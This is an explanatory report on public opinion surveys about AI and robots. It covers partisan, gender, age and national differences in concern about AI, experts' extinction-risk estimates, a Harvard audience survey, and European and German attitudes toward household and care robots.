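Whether Democrats or Republicans seem more worried depends on the question. Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reports that 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats felt this way in the June 2025 survey. Republicans had been the more concerned party since 2021. But when AP-NORC asked about the pace of AI development in September 2026, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said it was too fast.

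The change of president may explain part of the shift. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that Trump opposes a slowdown and that 67 percent of adults in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of his handling of AI. Some Democrats who call the pace too fast may also be expressing distrust of his administration. The parties agree more about aims. About 8 in 10 adults, with similar shares in both parties, said it was extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control.

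AI divides Americans by party, but less than most issues do. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost the 2024 election, would have handled each of eight policy areas better than Trump. On AI regulation, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans thought so, and that 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight. Labow reports that 39 percent of voters trust neither party to handle AI well.

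Women are more wary of AI than men are. In Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026), 68 percent of women and 58 percent of men said AI was advancing too quickly, while 11 percent of women and 22 percent of men expected it to have a positive effect on society. Unfamiliarity with chatbots can't fully explain this gap, because nearly as many women as men use them (47 and 50 percent), though more men use them daily.

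Polls disagree about which age group is more worried about the pace of AI. In AP-NORC's poll, people under 30 were more concerned about the pace of development than people aged 60 or over. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports the opposite, with voters aged 65 and over more likely than those under 30 to think things were moving too fast. But Fox asked registered voters about the *use* of AI, while AP-NORC asked all adults about its development. A student could be comfortable using AI and still want companies to stop improving it before graduation. The date of a poll also matters because young adults' views have been changing quickly.

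### Outside the United States

Americans are more concerned about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026, *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*). In South Korea, for instance, 16 percent were more concerned than excited in 2025, compared with 50 percent in the United States.

Views are more favourable still in parts of Asia. In a 2024 Ipsos survey published in Stanford University's AI Index, 83 percent of respondents in China, 80 percent in Indonesia and 77 percent in Thailand thought products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent in the United States. Ipsos interviews people online, and in countries where fewer people have good internet access, its respondents tend to be more urban and better educated than the population. The question was also about products, which people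 can like while worrying about what companies will build next.

Russians are more anxious. In November 2026, the pollster Russian Field and the magazine Naked Science asked 1,800 adults online whether fears that AI could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda (2026) reports that 18 percent called them definitely justified and 41 percent more justified than not, while 31 percent thought they were exaggerated. Worry was highest among people over 60, 68 percent of whom called the fears justified, compared with 49 percent of those under 30. Young Russians may therefore not share the rapid rise in concern seen among young Americans.

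### Experts and everyone else

In 2024 Pew put similar questions to more than 5,000 American adults and more than 1,000 published AI researchers living in the United States. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) summarises the results, which Pew published in 2025. The experts were much more optimistic, especially about medicine, education and the economy. Fifty-six percent of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public. Despite their optimism, the experts were almost as likely as the public to worry that the government would regulate AI too little (56 percent and 58 percent).

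In 2025, Loakman and Lin surveyed 76 people who work on AI and 212 who do not, mostly in Europe. Ninety percent of the public and 64 percent of practitioners opposed letting companies train AI on copyrighted material without consent. Seventy-four percent of the public and 32 percent of practitioners felt strongly that AI cannot be creative. The respondents came from email lists, social media and a survey-exchange site, so the percentages may not represent either group well. Still, the people who worried more about AI were less impressed by it. Gallup's respondents also thought AI did worse than people at every task they were asked about in both 2023 and 2026, so many people's distrust may come from doubts about its competence.

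Experts probably understand AI better than the public does, but they also earn their living from it, while other people may lose their jobs to it. Either of these differences could explain why experts are optimistic.

Some experts also consider a catastrophe possible. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, 1,321 estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median estimate was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, so a minority must have given much higher estimates than the rest (cited in Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*).

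Those answers are weak evidence of the true probability. AI Impacts asked another group of the researchers about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10 percent. That outcome is just one way the first could happen, so it cannot be more likely. The researchers were also inconsistent about dates. They gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116. Answers that change this much with small changes in wording suggest that the researchers have no settled theory of what will happen.

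Specialists who know how to build a model may not know how governments, companies and criminals will use it. The survey's average could also be biased, because people who consider AI dangerous may avoid the field or enter it to make it safer. Still, the survey shows that many specialists take the danger seriously. Most of them consider a catastrophe unlikely, which is some evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence that superintelligence would kill everyone.

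### What changes people's minds

The biggest recent rise in public concern about AI came before the alarming news of summer 2026, which suggests that such news does not drive opinion. In March, 55 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In late September, after the attack on Hugging Face, the figure was 53 percent.

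This is a fairly good sign that the attack did not change what people expected for themselves, since a break-in at a little-known company does not affect their electricity bills. They may still have become more worried about society as a whole.

Using AI more has not made people more favourable towards it either. Pew found that the share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33 percent in 2024 to 49 percent in 2026, although it changed the question slightly. Quinnipiac University (2026) reports that the share who have used AI to research a topic rose from 37 to 51 percent in about a year. Most users seem to find the tools helpful. Thirty percent of all adults, or about six in ten users, told Pew that chatbots improve their productivity, and only 5 percent of all adults said that chatbots harm it. People under 30 are among the heaviest users, but they are also the most likely to expect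 AI to harm society.

Using AI could still make a person like it more. National figures cannot rule this out, because other influences, such as fear of job losses, may outweigh the effect, and some people use AI only because their employer expects them to. To test this, researchers would have to follow the same people from before they start using AI until after.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at a public Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, following the same people but only for one evening. Soares, the book's co-author, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after.

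The main question was the one from AI Impacts about extinction or severe disempowerment, with an added instruction to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded. Attendees chose one of seven probability ranges, and Kestin and Soares calculated averages from the midpoints. The mean estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and the median moved from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range. Attendees who had known the least about the subject changed their minds the most.

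| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Unchanged | Lowered estimate | Mean change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

One person had heard nothing about the subject before. Only two of the ten experts lowered their estimates, which is too few to show that experts in general would.

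Altogether 29 people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 did not change. Kestin and Soares compared two explanations for this. Under the first, a person who changed was equally likely to move up or down. Under the second, the probability of moving up was 29/35, exactly the proportion they observed. The result is far more likely under the second explanation, by a factor of

(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ ÷ (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,734.

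This makes it very unlikely that people changed their answers at random. However, the factor is as large as it can be, because Kestin and Soares took the 29/35 from the same data. It also doesn't show why people changed their answers. Attendees may have found the arguments convincing, or they may have felt that a higher number was expected of them after an hour with a persuasive author. Anonymity reduces that pressure but does not remove it.

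Kestin and Soares interpret the results as a real change of belief, partly because people who changed their estimates also tended to become more confident. But effective persuasion would increase confidence whether the arguments were good or bad. The study had no control group, such as people who heard a sceptic like LeCun that evening, so it is unclear how much of the change came from these particular arguments and how much from hearing anyone argue well. Soares was also testing the effect of his own talk.

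Before the talk, 93 percent of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. People who choose to attend a talk about a book with that title may be unusually open to its argument. Nobody surveyed the audience again weeks later, so the change may have faded by the time they had to decide whether to vote, donate or write to a senator about AI.

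## Which jobs people will and will not give to robots

People who want AI companies to slow down may still want a robot to clean the oven. Polls about the pace of AI rarely mention household robots, but Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, has included questions about robots for years. In March 2012, its interviewers asked 26,751 people in 27 countries which uses of robots should have priority and which should be banned.

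### Housework is acceptable, childcare is not

About 70 percent of these Europeans viewed robots positively, and *Robots Like Me* (Wachsmuth, 2018) reports that only 23 percent viewed them negatively. But 60 percent wanted to ban robots from caring for children, the elderly and the disabled. According to *Attitudinal Change in Elderly Citizens Toward Social Robots*, only 3 percent favoured robots for care or education, and 69 percent would have felt uncomfortable letting a robot walk their dog.

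Housework provoked much less opposition than care, at least in Britain. Robohub's *What does the UK public think about robots?* (2013) reports that 61 percent of British respondents would have banned care robots, while only 11 percent would have banned domestic ones. But respondents were more tolerant of domestic robots than enthusiastic about them. Housework was not among the priorities they named most often, which were military and security work (64 percent), manufacturing (57), space exploration (45), and search and rescue (36).

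In *Robot shift from industrial production to social reproduction*, de Luca and Fortunati (2015) analysed the European data and found that people most wanted robots in areas where robots had long worked. People may accept what is familiar, or they may think machines suit dangerous and difficult work. The survey cannot separate these explanations, because engineers gave robots the dangerous work first.

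The 60 percent figure probably exaggerates the opposition to robots helping old people. The question put children, the elderly and the disabled into one category, so anyone who objected only to robot babysitters had to ban all three uses or none. The people most likely to need care also seem less hostile. De Luca and Fortunati found pensioners supportive of robots in healthcare and education, and *The Care-Dependent are Less Averse to Care Robots* reports that people who depend on care are less averse to robots providing it. It also notes that many people accept the idea of robot care if it would let them stay at home instead of moving into a nursing home.

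### A small fall that is large for public opinion

Gnambs and Appel's *Are robots becoming unpopular?* compared the 2012 answers with those from 2014 and 2017, covering 80,396 respondents in total. Interviewers first described a robot as "a machine which can assist humans in everyday tasks without constant guidance or instruction", and gave the examples of a factory helper, a robot cleaner, and a machine for dangerous work such as search and rescue. Respondents were therefore probably thinking of something useful when they answered.

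Gnambs and Appel measured people's general opinion of robots on a scale from 0 to 9 by adding up three answers, each worth 0 to 3 points. The questions covered people's overall view of robots, whether robots are good for society because they help people, and whether robots are necessary for work that is too hard or dangerous for humans. People also rated, from 0 to 9, how comfortable they would be with particular uses of robots.

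| What people rated | 2012 | 2014 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots in general | 6.20 | 6.01 | 5.79 |
| A robot helping them at work | 5.09 | 5.00 | 4.17 |
| A robot providing services and company to elderly or infirm people | – | 3.44 | 3.34 |
| A robot performing an operation on them | 2.90 | 2.99 | 3.19 |
| Travelling in a driverless car | – | 2.71 | 2.87 |

Gnambs and Appel express the changes as d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which is a measure of how widely individual answers spread around the average. For robots in general, the standard deviation was about 1.93, so

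d = (5.79 − 6.20) / 1.93 ≈ −0.21.

For robots at work, d was −0.30. Dividing the change in the average answer by the spread of answers makes changes on different scales comparable. If the answers followed bell curves, a randomly chosen person from 2012 would have liked robots more than a randomly chosen person from 2017 about 56 percent of the time, or 58 percent for robots at work. With no change, both figures would be 50 percent. Europeans' opinions therefore differed far more within any one year than the average opinion changed between 2012 and 2017.

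These shifts in European opinion of robots are still substantial, about as large as those produced by deliberate attempts to change people's attitudes. Gnambs and Appel cite a review of such attempts, in which the average effect was about 0.22 and effects rarely exceeded 0.33.

About nine tenths of the decline in opinion of robots at work came after 2014. Gnambs and Appel suggest that news about robots taking jobs may have caused it, but they can't test this with their data. A change in the survey's wording may also have contributed. Innovators Magazine's *Robots prove popular with Europeans* reports that in 2017 68 percent called "robots and artificial intelligence" good for society, whereas the earlier surveys asked about robots. Gnambs and Appel, however, say the questions were about robots in all three years. A change of wording in 2017 couldn't explain the whole decline in general opinion,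 because nearly half of it came between 2012 and 2014.

Men, people with more education and people in white-collar jobs liked robots somewhat more than others did. A person's age made almost no difference, but people in countries with a larger share of old people viewed robots more favourably. Gnambs and Appel think this may be because those countries have too few younger people to care for the old.

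### A humanoid in the house

The Eurobarometer definition covered robot cleaners, which were rare in 2012. By the summer of 2026, a third of Germans were using robot vacuums, according to *Smart Home* (2026) by Bitkom, the German digital industry's trade association. Bitkom also asked 1,159 people by telephone whether they could imagine using a humanoid robot at home. Forty-eight percent said they could (18 percent definitely, 30 percent probably), and 47 percent said they could not (27 percent definitely, 20 percent probably). Rohleder (2026), in *Smart Home 2026*, gives a margin of error of 3 points, so neither side had a clear lead.

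A year earlier, GFU and Oliver Wyman's *Hier sind die Roboter* (2025) reported an online survey of about 1,300 Germans. In it, 37 percent could imagine having a robot's help within five to ten years, 36 percent could not, and more than a quarter were in between. Bitkom's totals for both answers are higher, possibly because its question had no middle answer, so the two surveys are poor evidence that Germans became more open to robots over that year.

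Bitkom asked people open to a humanoid robot what they would have it do. Eighty-seven percent would let it tidy up, 73 percent clean, 64 percent load and unload the dishwasher, and 49 percent do the laundry. Fifty-five percent would let it help someone who needed care. That is about 42 percent of all respondents for tidying and 26 percent for care.

Hexagon, which sells measurement technology to factories and other customers, paid for a survey of 9,000 adults and 9,000 children in nine countries in late 2025. Hexagon's *Robot anxiety is highest where robots are least visible* (2026) reports that 63 percent of adults were comfortable with robots in factories and warehouses, compared with 46 percent in the home and 39 percent in classrooms. Prolific North's *Keep robots out of schools and hospitals* reports a second set of results, in which 68 percent would rather have a robot than a person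 lift heavy items at work. For looking after children or sick or elderly people, 71 percent preferred a human and 12 percent a robot.

All these sponsors have an interest in the results. Bitkom and GFU represent companies that sell electronics, and Hexagon's technology chief said the data confirmed that "the path to adoption runs through industry", where Hexagon already does business. These sponsors might be expected to exaggerate the public's enthusiasm, which makes the opposition they report more believable. Hexagon's ranking of tasks also resembles the 2012 ranking, which a public body sponsored.

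*Public perception of socially assistive robots for healthcare in the EU*, a survey with no robot maker behind it, found more support for robots in healthcare than Hexagon's survey did. Of its respondents, 72.7 percent had a fairly positive view of robots, and 58.2 percent somewhat agreed that robots for healthcare should be promoted. But they did not have to choose between a human and a robot, as Hexagon's respondents did, so they could support more robots in hospitals and still not want one to replace a nurse.

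### Hackers, injuries and eerie faces

When Hexagon asked adults what worried them most about robots at work, 51 percent chose hacking or misuse. Physical harm or malfunction worried 41 percent, and the same share chose the loss of jobs. In Bitkom's survey, 53 percent worried that a humanoid would mean giving up control in their own home, and 46 percent would find it eerie to have a human-like robot there.

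Bitkom found that 59 percent of Germans without smart-home technology were afraid of hacking. Among owners whose devices had failed in the previous year, 85 percent blamed the internet connection and nobody blamed a hacker. This is only mildly reassuring, because someone spying through a robot's camera would want the robot to keep working.

Concern about robots taking jobs has persisted for years. In both 2012 and 2014, 70 percent of Europeans agreed that robots steal people's jobs. Euronews (2025) reports that a majority still feared this in a later Eurobarometer survey, even though, according to the European Commission (2025), more than 60 percent viewed robots and AI at work positively. People can welcome a machine that makes their work physically easier and still suspect that their employer will need fewer workers as a result.

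Interviews bring out reasons that a fixed list of survey answers might miss. In *Attitudes of Arab Family Caregivers in Israel Toward Robot-Delivered Care*, the caregivers interviewed unanimously opposed robot care for their older relatives. They mentioned malfunctions and loneliness, but also a moral duty to look after one's parents, an objection that a more reliable robot would not remove. In *Is it always watching?* (2025), most participants had little concern about a social robot for themselves, but most worried about one for their children. One was uneasy about a robot recording the children's natural behaviour.

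None of these studies lists the end of humanity among the main reasons. Hexagon says machines "going rogue" are not the public's top concern, but its announcement gives no figure for that fear. Surveys could have missed it, because people can choose only from the answers offered, and a question about robots at work prompts answers about work. The interviews are better evidence because people could raise whatever they liked, though the samples were small and the subject was a robot in the home. Bitkom's respondents did worry about "loss of control", but they meant control of the household.

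So these results don't contradict the October 2026 poll in which a third of Americans saw a high risk of extinction from AI. Someone who fears extinction when a pollster asks about AI could still worry about a hacked camera when the question is about a kitchen robot.

### Does meeting a robot make people like it?

People who have used robots like them more. In the 2014 Eurobarometer survey, 82 percent of people with experience of robots had a positive view of them, compared with 60 percent of people without it. Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU, but declining* (2015) adds that 29 percent of the experienced group would buy a robot, compared with 7 percent of the others.

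Experience with robots may improve people's opinions of them, but the difference could also arise because people who already like robots are more likely to buy one. Education and occupation could affect both experience and opinion. A well-paid engineer is more likely than a retired cleaner to have used a robot, and probably had a better opinion of technology to begin with. People who own a robot vacuum have also chosen to keep it. Oliver Wyman's *Nearly half of German users consider household robots part of the family* reports that 40 percent of German users see their robot that way, but the survey did not include people who had returned theirs.

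The trend over time suggests that more experience with robots may do little to raise public approval. Between 2012 and 2014, the share of Europeans who had used a robot rose from about 12 to 14 percent, while the share with a positive view fell from 70 to 64 percent. Even if using a robot caused the entire 22-point difference in approval between users and non-users, the increase in users would have raised approval by only 0.4 points, so something else caused the decline.

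In Hexagon's comparison of nine countries, Britons were the least likely to have seen or used a robot (30 percent) and the most likely to be worried about robots (52 percent). Hexagon concludes that anxiety falls when people see robots working safely, but China does not fit this well. Seventy-five percent of Chinese adults had seen or used a robot, the highest share of any country, yet 44 percent were worried, slightly above the average of 42 percent. They were also the most excited about robots, so exposure may go with both stronger worry and stronger excitement.

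Studies that use real robots are more informative. *The Care-Dependent are Less Averse to Care Robots* summarises a review by Savela and colleagues, which found that these studies were more likely to report positive attitudes than studies that asked people to imagine a robot. The studies probably differed in other ways, including who volunteered. *Public Evaluation on Potential Social Impacts of Fully Autonomous Cybernetic Avatars* (2025) describes a robot demonstration where visitors were interested in using such robots in daily life and at work, and mainly doubted that the robots could finish their tasks reliably. But people who go to a robot demonstration are likely to be interested in robots already.

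In a convincing test, researchers would lend robots to a random half of a group of households and survey everyone before and after. They would also have to find out what people had learned. In Hexagon's announcement, the robotics researcher Michael Szollosy describes people meeting a small, friendly robot and apparently thinking, "Oh, that's not going to take over the world." They are right about that robot, but they learn nothing from it about an AI system that can break into computers, so meeting it would not be a good reason to stop fearing AI.

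### The helper in the kitchen and the technology people want slowed

To a large extent, people distinguish a cleaning machine from the AI that frightens them, as defenders of household robots say they should. Their acceptance depends on the job and on how much authority the machine has. In Bitkom's survey, 42 percent wanted an AI that would help them organise the household, but 24 percent wanted AI to control their devices independently. Forty-eight percent would use a humanoid only for simple tasks such as cleaning. Hexagon found that just 14 percent of adults wanted robots in charge at work. In the Eurobarometer survey that Euronews describes, 67 percent accepted AI for keeping workers safe and 16 percent accepted it for firing them automatically.

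These answers fit the preference for slower, supervised development that Americans have expressed in polls. It is consistent to want a robot's help with the dishes and also want limits on what AI may decide.

The distinction is less clear when the helper is a humanoid. Nearly half of Germans reject household humanoids, although robot vacuums are now common in Germany. Part of the objection is to the human shape. A humanoid that takes spoken orders and plans its own work would also be a product of the AI development that many people want slowed, though its owner might not see it that way. Many people do not separate robots from AI. Fifty-six percent of British adults told Hexagon they consider chatbots to be robots, and some pollsters combine robots and AI in one question.

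None of these surveys reports how the same people answered both questions, so they don't show how many people who want AI slowed would buy a household robot. A pollster could find out by asking the same people about the pace of AI and about a robot that loads the dishwasher, then asking whether they would give up improvements to the robot to slow AI down.
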